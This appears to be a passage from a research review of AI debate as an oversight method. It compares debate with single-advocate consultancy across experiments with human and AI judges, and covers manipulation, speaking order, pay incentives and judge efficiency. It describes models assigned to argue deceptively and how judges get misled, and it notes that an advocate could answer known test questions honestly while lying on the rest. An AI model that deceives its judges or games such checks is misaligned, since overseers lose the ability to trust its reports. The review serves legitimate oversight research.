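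Even after a debate, accuracy was 57.6%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two options, and with 92 people the 95% confidence interval includes chance. Khan and colleagues' human judges reached 88%, but they had more training and could also rely on quotations that software had checked. By contrast, someone who has never heard of Concorde and can't look it up has only the two models' conflicting claims to go on. The theory of withheld and forged evidence would predict this difference in accuracy, but the experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause.

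In another condition, 89 people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a related one. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% after it, which was not significantly better than chance. Final accuracy was almost the same as when the debate and the question were about the same statement, so the benefit may carry over to related questions. Establishing that would require a much larger sample.

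In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues found that ordinary online participants judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate between two opposed AI advocates than after consultancy, in which they heard from only one. This held both for participants who accepted the scientific consensus and for those who doubted it.

### AI models as judges

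Carro and colleagues also showed the debates to eight AI models, with much less consistent results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was almost statistically significant. Three other commercial models, GPT-4o and two versions of Gemini, showed no significant change. All three small open models became less accurate, but only Gemma 3 4B's drop, from 72% to 48%, was significant.

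The small models' verdicts depended heavily on the order of the arguments. Llama 3.1 8B was right 83% of the time when the case for the true statement came first and 42% when it came second.

Only Claude Sonnet 4 also judged consultancies. Its accuracy fell from 84% to 77% in that condition, and in a direct comparison its final scores with one advocate and with two did not differ significantly. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate added little because the models already knew most of the relevant facts. This agrees with Kenton and colleagues' results when no text was hidden from the judge. Elasky and colleagues likewise found no benefit on code and logic tasks when the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong.

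To create judges with more to learn, Carro and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4 to adopt a true or false general belief about each topic. Neither debate nor consultancy significantly changed accuracy averaged over the two kinds of judge, but in each format the two kinds moved in opposite directions. Consultancy brought both closer to 50% accuracy, with judges holding the false belief rising from 11% to 21% and those holding the true belief falling from 92% to 75%. This is what would happen if the judge tended to accept whatever the consultant argued. After a debate, accuracy fell from 13% to 8% among judges with the false belief and rose slightly, from 91% to 93%, among those with the true belief. Given a case for each side, the model apparently favored the one that fitted its instructions.

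The judge's instructions may explain part of this. It was told to answer from its assigned point of view, but to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that stuck to its assigned belief may have been following the first instruction rather than failing to understand the debate.

### Several judges instead of one

Carro and colleagues also tested whether groups do better than individuals. They formed 72 groups of three from people who had separately read the same debate, and took the majority's answer. Group accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident votes, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, and both gains were significant.

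Most of the improvement over individual judges probably comes from combining their votes. In the three experiments that supplied these groups, about 59% of people were right after the debate. If three such people voted independently, their majority would be right about 63% of the time. Discussing the debate as a group did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, although confidence rose.

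None of the voting or discussion schemes significantly improved AI judges' accuracy over their starting answers. When all the judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and had to agree on a verdict, discussion lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%, mainly because groups with a correct majority gave up the right answer. In groups of seven that mixed different models and assigned personalities, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%.

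Khan and colleagues asked the same AI judge for several verdicts on each debate and consultancy transcript. Taking the majority verdict raised accuracy by 4 points in debate but lowered it by up to half a point in consultancy. Repeated votes can cancel out a judge's random errors, but they can't correct a mistake that a persuasive consultant leads the judge to make every time.

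## How much of the benefit comes from the chance to reply?

An opponent can give a judge three things that a lone advocate doesn't. Suppose a builder tells a homeowner that a damp wall needs a £9,000 repair, and the homeowner asks a surveyor to look at it. The surveyor may bring new evidence, such as a photograph of a leaking gutter above the wall. The surveyor's opinion that the repair is unnecessary is also informative, if the surveyor knows about damp and gains nothing either way. The surveyor can offer both of these without hearing the builder's case, but has to hear it to answer it, for example by pointing out that the builder measured the damp just after heavy rain.

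Most experiments that compare debate with consultancy don't separate the effect of replies from the effect of new evidence. When researchers assign the two sides, the judge learns nothing from the opponent's disagreement itself, because the opponent would disagree whatever the truth was. But the opponent still provides both new evidence and replies, so either could explain a rise in accuracy. This matters for one-sided persuasion studies too. Researchers could imitate most of a debate by giving people a persuasive conversation and then a separate case for the other side, but the results would be misleading if replies have a large effect.

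### One-turn and two-turn debates

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested evidence and argument separately. Freelance writers read science-fiction stories and argued for one of two answers to a question in up to 500 characters, with one to three quotations. The researchers then gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to choose an answer. Every worker could open the full story, which was far too long to read in that time. Some also saw the quotations for both answers, and others saw the quotations and the arguments.

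Workers did worst with the story alone and best with the story and quotations. Adding the arguments did not clearly help. A quarter of the workers who answered a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments. The researchers suggested that the arguments might have failed because they were independent of each other, so neither exposed the other's weaknesses.

The same team tested this idea later that year in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Ten professional writers wrote counter-arguments to existing arguments, and were told to respond to what each argument said rather than just argue for the other answer. In one story, an alien ship carried human captives. The true answer was that the ship wanted to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the false answer was that it wanted to deliver them to bounty hunters. The writer defending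 the true answer replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The opposing writer called the true argument deceptive and replied that, based on clues in the text, the masters were probably bounty hunters.

The researchers picked sixteen judges for their performance in a pilot and gave them up to five minutes for each judgment. The judges chose an answer after the first arguments and again after the counter-arguments. In a comparison condition, they saw quotations without arguments. The table gives the share of correct answers under two bonus schemes, the second of which rewarded judges for abstaining when unsure.

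| | First judgment | Second judgment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations only, ordinary bonus | 74.8% | 74.8% | 0 |
| Arguments and replies, ordinary bonus | 72.8% | 72.2% | −0.6 |
| Quotations only, bonus for abstaining | 63.3% | 66.7% | +3.4 |
| Arguments and replies, bonus for abstaining | 60.6% | 64.7% | +4.1 |

Compared with quotations alone, replies changed accuracy by less than a point in either direction, and the researchers found no significant effect of the arguments or the replies. Judges saw quotations in both conditions, so this is a fairly direct test of whether replies help people when the evidence stays the same.

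The test has other weaknesses. The panel was small, and judges who could search the story themselves were already right about three-quarters of the time under the ordinary bonus. Each argument received one reply, from a writer who had not written the opposing case, and nobody answered the replies. Some replies were also hard to use. In the bounty-hunter dispute, judges had to know that something was missing from a story of about 5,000 words to tell that the true side's reply was correct. Debate did beat consultancy in the later experiments by Michael and colleagues, where the judges couldn't read the story and the debaters could keep answering each other.

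### A critic who is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues came closer to separating the three contributions, but with AI models as judges. A strong model, called the proposer, writes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second copy of the same model, called the critic, reads the solution and states whether it agrees. The two then make two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. Hidden tests, or an exact answer grid for the puzzles, show whether the judge was right. In the consultancy version, the proposer defends its solution and there is no critic.

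The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Scores here run from 0 to 100. A judge who approved every solution would score below 50, even if most solutions were right.

They also ran versions without the speeches, in which the judge saw only the solution, or the solution and the critic's first message. The table gives the change in the judge's score for five pairings of models. The last column shows, for consultancy and then for debate, how often judges who reached a correct verdict had worked through their own check.

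| Debaters and judge | Task | Debate compared with consultancy | Critic's first message compared with solution alone | Verdicts with a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | +18.5 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | +17.7 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | +14.0 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | −1.6 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
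| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | +2.3 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

A pairing gained only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said instead of summarising it. Three of the five pairings met both conditions, and all three gained. In the gpt-oss pairing, which didn't gain, the critic was slightly worse than a judge that saw only the solution, and the judge largely stopped checking once there was a critic. In all five pairings, models were better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that advantage alone wasn't enough.

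The successful pairings met both conditions and the others met neither, so the results can't show which matters more. The successful pairings also used the most capable models. Elasky and colleagues treat the conditions as a hypothesis that fits five cases, and they suggest measuring both before relying on debate.

Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the critic's first message agreed with judges who saw the full debate on 94% to 99% of verdicts. In two of the three, the first message alone raised the judge's score slightly more than the full debate did, with each gain measured against its own baseline.

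The critic reads the solution before writing its first message, so the message is more than an independent opinion and may point to a case where the solution fails. The experiment therefore shows that the judges benefited from an objection to the answer, but gained nothing more from the later argument, in which the proposer defended its work and the critic responded.

Adding a second consultant didn't provide the same benefit. On the two Qwen code pairings, the researchers ran versions in which two consultants separately solved the problem and defended their own solutions, without seeing each other's work. The judge's score rose by a non-significant 2.1 points over ordinary consultancy in one pairing and fell by a significant 5.6 points in the other. The gain therefore came from having someone examine the particular solution in front of the judge, not from extra advocacy by another copy of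 the model.

The size of the gain depended heavily on how well the judge did alone. For the largest Qwen debaters, the researchers reran the verdicts with a judge as large as the debaters and with simpler instructions that no longer told it to distrust the proposer's defence.

| What the judge saw | Smaller judge | Smaller judge, simpler instructions | Larger judge | Larger judge, simpler instructions |
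|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution alone | 66.1 | 74.6 | 80.1 | 78.8 |
| Solution and defence (consultancy) | 69.2 | 77.4 | 80.5 | 82.0 |
| Solution and critic's first message | 84.6 | 84.7 | 84.7 | 84.6 |
| Full debate | 83.3 | 84.7 | 83.7 | 83.9 |

Across the table, scores with a critic barely change, while scores without one rise by up to 14 points. Debate's lead over consultancy falls from 14 points to 7 with simpler instructions, to about 3 with a larger judge, and to a statistically non-significant 2 with both. In the successful pairings, judges who heard from a critic scored within 3 points of the critic, so they became about as reliable as the critic but no more reliable.

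This looks a lot like the benefit of a trustworthy second opinion, and the Opus pairing gives more evidence for that. Judging alone, Opus 4.5 rejected many correct solutions. After the critic's first message, it accepted 33 percentage points more of the correct solutions and 9 points more of the wrong ones. A critic that had to object to every solution couldn't have reassured the judge in this way.

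Replies may matter more in an assigned debate, because the judge knows the opponent will disagree and has to decide from the content of the arguments, not from whether the opponent agrees. The critics in these experiments also weren't told to mislead anyone. A dishonest critic's false objection might stand unless the proposer had a chance to answer it.

Letting the critic agree also has a drawback. In a pilot on olympiad mathematics, a proposer misread a problem about sharing candy among students and wrongly answered 300. The critic confirmed the arithmetic and endorsed the answer without questioning that reading of the problem. An opponent told to disagree would at least have looked for a mistake.

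All of these tasks let the judge test an objection, for instance by working through an example input by hand. Elasky and colleagues don't claim that the result holds for tasks such as planning research, where a judge can't test objections this way. They also studied verdicts on finished transcripts, not training. In training, an extra rebuttal turn helped more when the AI judge was weaker, according to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

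Other experiments without human judges give conflicting results on how much exchange is useful. *MADRAG* (2026), a study of AI essay scoring, found that an AI judge scored essays most reliably after a single exchange, in which an advocate cited the essay's strengths and a sceptic replied. A second round made the scores much worse. In a pilot for *When Order Matters* (2026), three AI agents discussed 50 hard science questions, and the accuracy of their majority answer kept rising until about the fourth round. But further rounds let those agents correct their own answers, whereas the two sides in a debate before a judge usually keep their positions.

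### Manipulation that nobody answered

The detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues used human judges and included rebuttals, but it can't show how well a rebuttal works against manipulation. It used 68 debates based on four stories. In 64 of them, one side used one kind of manipulation (anchoring, logical fallacies, jargon or verbosity), and the other four had no manipulation. Each participant judged one debate.

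People chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when the first speaker's case was the manipulated one and 49.7% when the second speaker's was. The 8.6-point shift toward the manipulated side is half of that gap. Estimates for the four kinds of manipulation ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant alone, and the experiment was too small to rank them.

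The 72 people who read the plain debates chose the first speaker 70.8% of the time, slightly more often than people did when the first speaker's case was manipulated. Manipulation therefore seems to have helped second speakers, and there is no sign that it helped first speakers, but 72 people are too few to establish the difference.

The opponent's speeches stayed the same throughout, so nobody answered the manipulation. The debates were even less like live ones because the researchers told the debaters to rebut a fixed summary of the opposing accusation, not the opponent's wording. Even in the plain debates, neither side could pick up on a phrase the other had used or answer the other's rebuttal. The researchers had good reason for this, because it let them change one side's style while holding the rest of the debate constant. The screening on AI judges also probably makes the 8.6 points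 larger than the effect of manipulation in general.

One result suggests that an opponent who pointed out the manipulation would have reduced its effect. After giving their verdicts, participants said which side had seemed more biased in its style or reasoning. The 88 who correctly named the manipulated side had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else who read a manipulated debate. This is only a correlation, and people who had already rejected a side may have been readier to call it biased.

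But judges might struggle to tell whether an accusation of manipulation is true. People reported some bias in 55% of the manipulated debates and 49% of the plain ones, so they could barely tell the two apart. A dishonest debater could accuse an honest one of using tricks, just as the writer on the false side of the bounty-hunter question called the true argument deceptive, and many judges might agree.

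Spotting manipulation also didn't make people more accurate. Those who identified the manipulative side were right about the culprit 52% of the time, compared with 51% for the rest. This is expected because the researchers made the true side manipulative as often as the false one. Discounting a manipulative speaker helps a judge find the truth only if liars manipulate more than honest speakers do.

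### Who speaks first and who speaks last

Liu and colleagues found a larger gap in accuracy when they compared debates by speaking order. Participants were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. In the plain debates, the figures were 75% and 32%.

The researchers attribute this to order, which they describe as balanced because the true side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. But they never varied the order within a story, so the gap could come from the stories themselves. Among participants who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the two stories where the true side spoke first, and 51% and 29% in the other two. If the second pair of mysteries was harder, accuracy would have been lower there even without any effect of order.

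The six AI judges that screened the debates provide a small check on this. On the plain versions, they were right in 5 of 12 verdicts on the two stories in which the true side spoke first, and in 8 of 12 on the two in which it spoke second, so they evidently didn't find the second pair harder. People and AI models may find different stories difficult, or speaking order may affect them differently, but 24 verdicts are too few to tell which.

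An AI judge favored the later speaker in another experiment. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues had four AI models debate 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half the time in five of the six pairings of models. Because the questions had no correct answer, the result can't show whether the judge finds the truth.

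This need not conflict with the human result. In the turn-by-turn format, the second speaker has both a later position and an extra reply, because they can answer the first speaker in every round and nobody can answer their final speech. Liu's debaters also spoke in turn, but both sides wrote their rebuttals to fixed summaries, so going second gave a debater no more to respond to. If order caused the gap in Liu's experiment, it did so through position alone.

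To avoid favoring the second speaker, Carro and colleagues used simultaneous debate in their later experiments. Both sides wrote each round before seeing what the other had written for it. This removes the extra reply, but it also leaves neither side able to answer the last round. The researchers also swapped the order in which the judge read the arguments, to balance the effect of position. *When Order Matters* reports a further problem when AI agents speak in turn without a separate judge, because the first speaker tends to have too much influence on the group.

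These findings make it harder to interpret corrections that always come last, such as the debunking conversation that followed the conspiracy experiments of Costello and colleagues. If people give more weight to what they hear last, the correction worked partly because of its timing, and it would work less well if the misleading model spoke again afterwards. If people give more weight to what they hear first, the correction worked despite its timing, and an opponent who spoke earlier might do even better. A correction that comes last also goes unanswered, which is the advantage that debaters compete for in a turn-by-turn format.

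Researchers could separate these effects by adding two randomly assigned groups that the conspiracy experiments lacked. One group would hear the debunking before the case for the conspiracy. In the other, the first model could respond to the correction.

### Live replies before human judges

Very little evidence shows what live replies add for human judges. The 2022 experiment by Parrish and colleagues came closest to testing this directly, and it found no benefit. But its replies weren't live, because no debater could respond to them, and the judges could search the story. In the debates where human judges did better than with consultancy, the opponent supplied facts or quotations as well as replies. None of the five conditions that Carro and colleagues ran with human judges presented the two opposing cases without rebuttals. The much older contests on maths problems by Boudreau and McCubbins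 have the same limitation.

In one of Carro's conditions, each participant read a debate and then discussed it live with two AI models assigned to opposite statements, over three turns of up to 50 words. Accuracy rose from 54.3% after the debate to 57.1% after the discussion, but the change wasn't significant. The experiment had no matching group who simply thought for longer, and participants had already read three rounds of argument before the discussion began.

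The missing experiment would give every judge the same two opening cases with the same evidence. One group would decide from those alone, while the other would also see the advocates answer each other. Researchers would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70%. That is nearly four times as many people as read the main debates in Carro's study. Detecting a rise of 5 points would take roughly 1,500 in each group.

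The result would probably depend on how predictable the opposing case was. Two copies of the same model can often guess each other's arguments and answer them in their opening speeches. A live reply helps most when the opponent introduces something nobody could have predicted, such as an invented document. But Michael, Khan and their colleagues used software to verify quotations, and Liu's debaters were told not to make up facts. These rules limited the kind of falsehood that a live reply should help most against, so even if replies added little in these experiments, they could still help a lot against an advocate who is free to invent evidence.

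## How much depends on the judge's incentives, time and prior beliefs?

People who talk to a chatbot in a survey usually lose nothing by believing a falsehood. Perhaps participants in one-sided persuasion studies accept false claims because they have no reason to be careful, and a judge with money at stake would resist them. If so, we could learn little about debate from the persuasion results, and the cheapest protection against false claims would be to pay judges for correct verdicts.

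### Paying people to be right

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for correct answers in a quiz. (A different team ran the detective-story debates.) In the first experiment, 888 quiz takers each answered ten two-option questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some worked alone. The rest chatted about each question with a persuader, which was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant who earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer assigned to the persuader.

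For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers knew their partner might be a person or an AI, and that the partner's advice might not be helpful. The rules banned web searches and AI tools. The design is close to assigned consultancy with paid judges, but it also includes a group with no adviser, which many consultancy experiments lack.

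A follow-up experiment used the model DeepSeek v3 and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. The table gives the share of correct answers. The fourth column averages the two before it to estimate how people would do if the persuader were honest half the time.

| Persuader | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer | Average of the two | Quiz takers working alone |
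|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% | 70.2% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 83.6% | 57.8% | 70.7% | 75.3% |

Pay did not stop people from accepting false arguments. Claude lowered people's accuracy by 15.1 points when it argued for wrong answers and raised it by 12.2 when it argued for right ones. For DeepSeek, the drop was 17.5 points and the gain was 8.3. Paid quiz takers whose adviser was honest half the time did no better than people with no adviser.

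These figures understate how persuasive Claude was when it told the truth, because the quiz takers already knew 70% of the answers and so had more correct answers to lose than mistakes to fix. Claude's honest arguments removed about 41% of the mistakes that people made alone, while its dishonest arguments removed about 22% of their correct answers. The overall effect was still slightly negative because 22% of the correct answers amounted to more answers than 41% of the mistakes.

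Prior knowledge also explains most of the truth advantage, which can look like an ability to detect lies. People followed Claude 88.6% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 45.7% when it argued for the wrong one, an advantage of about 43 points. (These figures come from the paper's separate measure of compliance, which doesn't exactly match its accuracy figures.) But people who ignored their partner and answered as the solo group did would have agreed with a truthful persuader 70% of the time and a deceptive one 30% of the time, an advantage of about 40 points.

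The experiment had no unpaid group, so it can't show how much the money helped. Pay may have made people more careful. The money gave them a reason to check an argument, but they had no source to check it against. Liu, Salvi and colleagues also note that changing your mind about a trivia question has few consequences. People might resist more when a belief matters to their identity or relationships, whether or not the belief is true.

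Quiz takers had nothing to consult, so they may have relied on how sure the persuader sounded. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for human persuaders, and used words such as "definitely" and "completely" more often. In a statistical analysis, those words accounted for part of Claude's advantage over people. DeepSeek used them even more often but was less persuasive overall, so a confident tone can't be the whole explanation.

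### Learning to distrust a persuader

The AI models became less persuasive as the quiz went on. At the first question, people followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed human persuaders. That lead shrank by about one point with each question, while the human persuaders were as effective at the end as at the start. DeepSeek's lead started at about 7 points and shrank by about 0.8 points per question.

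Most of the decline came when the models argued for wrong answers. Compliance with Claude's false arguments fell by 1.6 points per question, or about 14 points over the quiz. Compliance with its true arguments fell by less than half a point per question, which could be due to chance. DeepSeek's results were similar. We would expect this if people were learning to spot bad arguments and not just tiring of the AI, but the difference between the two declines could also be due to chance.

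Quiz takers may have learned to be warier of Claude from questions they could already answer. Liu, Salvi and colleagues looked for moments when Claude argued for a wrong answer and the quiz taker stayed at least 80% confident in the right one. People followed Claude 72.6% of the time before such a moment and 60.5% afterwards. Some of that drop reflects the general decline over the quiz, but the same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference (60.0% before and 59.1% after).

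This helps to explain why Jones and colleagues got a different result. Their students, who were discussing puzzles they found hard, needed to see the correct answers before they could tell a reliable adviser from an unreliable one. Someone who knows a few of the answers can use them to test the adviser. A supervisor could do the same by mixing in questions with known answers, although an advocate that recognised the test questions could be honest on those and lie on the rest.

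Most persuasion studies measure only a first encounter, when AI models seem to be most persuasive. Judges who work with the same model for weeks may be harder to mislead. The ten-question quiz was too short to show whether Claude's persuasiveness would keep declining, and at the end Claude was still slightly more persuasive than paid human persuaders.

### What judges had to work with

The main studies gave their judges very different resources. A dash in the table marks a missing detail.

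| Study | Pay for accuracy | Time or length | Practice | Could question advocates | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | None listed | Median 5 to 10 minutes | One persuasive conversation | Yes | – |
| Liu, Salvi and colleagues | Yes | About two messages from the persuader per question | Ten questions | Yes | None; web search banned |
| Michael and colleagues | Leaderboard, on top of hourly pay | Judge decides when to stop | Many sessions; judges also debated | Yes | Verified quotations |
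| Khan and colleagues | – | Three rounds | Several weeks of training and selection | Some judges | Verified quotations |
| Rahman and colleagues | None listed | About 11 minutes | Average of 6.6 consultancies and 8.8 debates | Yes | Only what advocates cited |
| Carro and colleagues | – | Three rounds | One session | Only in consultancy | None; told not to look things up |
| Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues | $0.50 for a correct verdict | About 15 minutes | One debate | No | – |

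Khan's human judges did much better after a debate than Carro's, but the two studies differ in several ways at once, so we can't attribute the gap to training or any other single factor. Similarly, the detective-story judges could earn a bonus for a correct verdict, yet only about half of their verdicts were right. That doesn't show that bonuses are useless, because those judges also faced deliberate manipulation and couldn't ask questions.

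Separating the causes would require an experiment that changes one thing at a time. None of the seven studies randomly assigned judges to different rates of pay or time limits. Parrish and colleagues did use two bonus schemes with otherwise similar tasks in their two-turn debates. Judges' first answers were correct about 12 percentage points less often when the bonus rewarded them for abstaining if unsure, perhaps because they abstained more. But under both schemes, judges who saw arguments did 2 to 3 points worse than judges who saw only quotations, so the change in incentives had little effect on whether the arguments helped.

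Comparing judges within one study also holds conditions constant. In the human debates run by Michael and colleagues, all judges had the same pay scheme, rules and kind of evidence, and average accuracy was 84%. Yet the two best judges were right in all 36 debates they judged between them, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. Some of that spread is luck, because no judge saw many debates, but the rest suggests that choosing good judges could matter as much as choosing a good format.

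Judges in that study spent more rounds on consultancies than on debates, but the extra time did not make up for the lack of an opponent, and their judgments were still less accurate. In the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, sessions in both formats lasted about 11 minutes, and judges did better after debates. Neither study deliberately varied the time, so we don't know how much worse judges would do if they had to hurry.

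### How little of a debate must a judge read?

If people are to supervise AI systems at scale, the time each verdict takes will limit how many they can give. The 2018 result on debate established which problems debate can settle in principle, but left open how much of the transcript the judge must read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how little of a debate a judge needs to inspect to decide it correctly. They measured this in bits, the zeros and ones that make up the question and the transcript.

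The main idea is cross-examination. Suppose the answer to a question depends on a calculation with a million small steps, each of which combines two earlier results by a simple rule. The debate could go like this:

1. The first debater writes down the result of every step.
2. The second debater either accepts the calculation or gives the number of one step that is wrong.
3. The judge reads that number, which takes 20 bits because 2^20 is slightly more than a million.
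4. The judge reads the claimed result of that step and its two inputs, which takes 3 more bits, and checks whether the rule was followed.

The judge reads 23 bits and ignores almost everything the first debater wrote. If the final answer is false, the calculation must contain at least one wrong step, which an honest opponent can point out. If the calculation is correct, a dishonest opponent can only point to a step that passes the check. In general, the judge must read log₂(*s*) + 3 bits for a calculation with *s* steps, so a billion steps would require only 33 bits.

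Brown-Cohen and colleagues then applied the same trick to the judge's work. One debater writes out everything the judge would have done to assess the whole debate, and the other points to a mistake in it. They proved that for any problem that debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge has to read grows only with the logarithm of the size of the question, so doubling the size adds just a few bits.

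Debate can't reduce the number of bits the judge reads much further. A judge who reads *k* bits can take account of at most 2^*k* parts of the question and the debate, so if a question has *n* parts that all matter, the judge must read at least log₂(*n*) bits.

The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited ability, that the honest one always makes the best move, and that the judge never makes a mistake. The last assumption is especially important because the whole verdict depends on one check. A judge who gets a tenth of these checks wrong could get far more than a tenth of the verdicts wrong, since a dishonest debater would try to steer the dispute toward the steps the judge finds hardest.

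Bits are also a poor measure of human time. A person may need an hour to understand one step in an unfamiliar proof, and many disputes don't divide into steps that a judge can check without knowing the context. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* uses a measure closer to human effort, the number of questions a protocol requires a person to judge. But it too assumes that the person answers each question when asked, and it doesn't count how long each answer takes.

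Experimental debates have so far been short enough for judges to read in full. Carro's debates contained at most 600 words. The theory matters more for debates that run to thousands of pages, where a judge can read only a tiny part or nothing at all.

### Judges who already hold a view

A judge may also bring strong opinions to the debate, as Irving and colleagues worried in 2018. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* compared judges with opposing views about COVID-19. The researchers surveyed 650 Americans and chose 34 with mainstream scientific views and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work.

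The judges assessed claims that scientific papers had confirmed or contradicted. One true claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical masks. A strong supporter of masks might reject it because it sounds like an attack on masks. In each session, the judge gave a verdict and a confidence rating, went through three rounds with one or two copies of GPT-4o, and then answered again. Judges could ask questions in both formats. The copies of GPT-4o could cite a mixture of reliable and misleading web pages, but the judges couldn't open the pages.

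| Judges | Consultancy, before → after | Debate, before → after | Debate's lead at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 63.4% → 55.9% | 64.2% → 71.1% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% | 4.7 points (not significant) |
| All | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% | 10.1 points |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. Its lead over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical judges because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges more accurate. The paper's abstract describes these leads as improvements, which makes it sound as though debate helped mainstream judges three times as much. The difference between the leads is also uncertain, because a test of whether debate's advantage depended on prior belief was not significant (*p* = 0.13).

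In the published counts, the two groups differed mainly when the consultant argued for a falsehood. Mainstream judges ended up agreeing with it 71% of the time and sceptics 53%. When it argued for the truth, they agreed 86% and 82% of the time, respectively. The truth advantage was therefore about 15 points for mainstream judges and 29 for sceptics.

Sceptics may have been warier of an AI adviser in general. When they started with a wrong answer and the consultant argued for it, 13 of 47 verdicts still changed to the right one, compared with 4 of 43 among mainstream judges. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not measure distrust directly. But if the explanation is right, a lone adviser is most dangerous to people who tend to trust it, and an opponent protects them by giving them a reason to doubt it.

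The experiment is a weaker test of prior beliefs than it appears. Before the sessions, sceptics were almost as accurate as mainstream judges, so their general views about the pandemic had little bearing on these particular claims. Carro and colleagues, by contrast, wrote each pair of statements so that a false general belief would lead people toward the false statement, and accuracy in their experiments still rose after debate.

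### Confidence in the first answer

A judge's confidence about a specific claim may matter more than their general outlook. Rahman and colleagues divided the sessions by how confident the judge was before hearing any arguments.

| Confidence before | Format | Correct at the end | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40) | Consultancy | 56.4% | 40.7% | 53.6% |
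| Low (0–40) | Debate | 76.7% | 11.8% | 61.5% |
| Moderate (40–70) | Consultancy | 56.3% | 35.6% | 46.5% |
| Moderate (40–70) | Debate | 66.7% | 20.2% | 50.0% |
| Strong (70–100) | Consultancy | 63.4% | 26.7% | 41.9% |
| Strong (70–100) | Debate | 70.7% | 13.1% | 33.3% |

At every level of confidence, judges were much less likely to give up a correct answer after a debate than after a consultancy. The differences in how often they corrected a wrong answer were not significant at any level. Carro's judges showed the same pattern, so two experiments suggest that having an opponent mainly keeps people who are already right from being talked out of their answer. After a debate, confident judges who were wrong changed their minds only a third of the time. They had heard the case for the correct answer, but they had also heard someone argue for the answer they preferred.

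Debate's lead over consultancy was largest, at 20 points, among judges who began unsure. In Carro's experiments, less confident judges also gained about 4 points more from debate than confident ones, though that difference could be due to chance. Costello and colleagues studied only people who were fairly unsure about a conspiracy theory. Unsure people are the easiest for a lone persuader to move, and they may also benefit most from hearing an opponent.

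Debate also gave judges a better sense of how likely they were to be right. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always said 50% would score 0.25. The score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after consultancy. This measure is imperfect because a judge who was guessing between two answers might have reported a confidence of zero instead of 50%.

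If judges' confidence ratings were more accurate, supervisors could keep the verdicts that judges feel sure about and send the rest for further checks. Carro's debate judges were right in 61.3% of all their verdicts and in 74% of those with a confidence of at least 75. Even in the debates by Michael and colleagues, which had skilled human advocates and verified quotations, judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time.

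### Limits of the COVID-19 comparison

The order of the sessions may have favored debate. Rahman and colleagues ran all the consultancies first, with 68 judges. They then invited back 51 of those judges for the debates, chosen because they had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore a selected group with several sessions of practice. They were only about 2 points more accurate before the arguments began, but they may have been better at using the arguments. Each judge also gave several verdicts, so the 448 sessions in each format provide less evidence than verdicts from 448 different people would.

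The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* added human judges who assessed claims about climate change. Debate led consultancy by only 3.8 points. The consultant chose which side to defend, a setup called open consultancy, and was right 92.5% of the time, so a judge could have scored 92.5% by always agreeing. Both the topic and the type of consultancy changed, so it isn't clear which of them reduced the lead.

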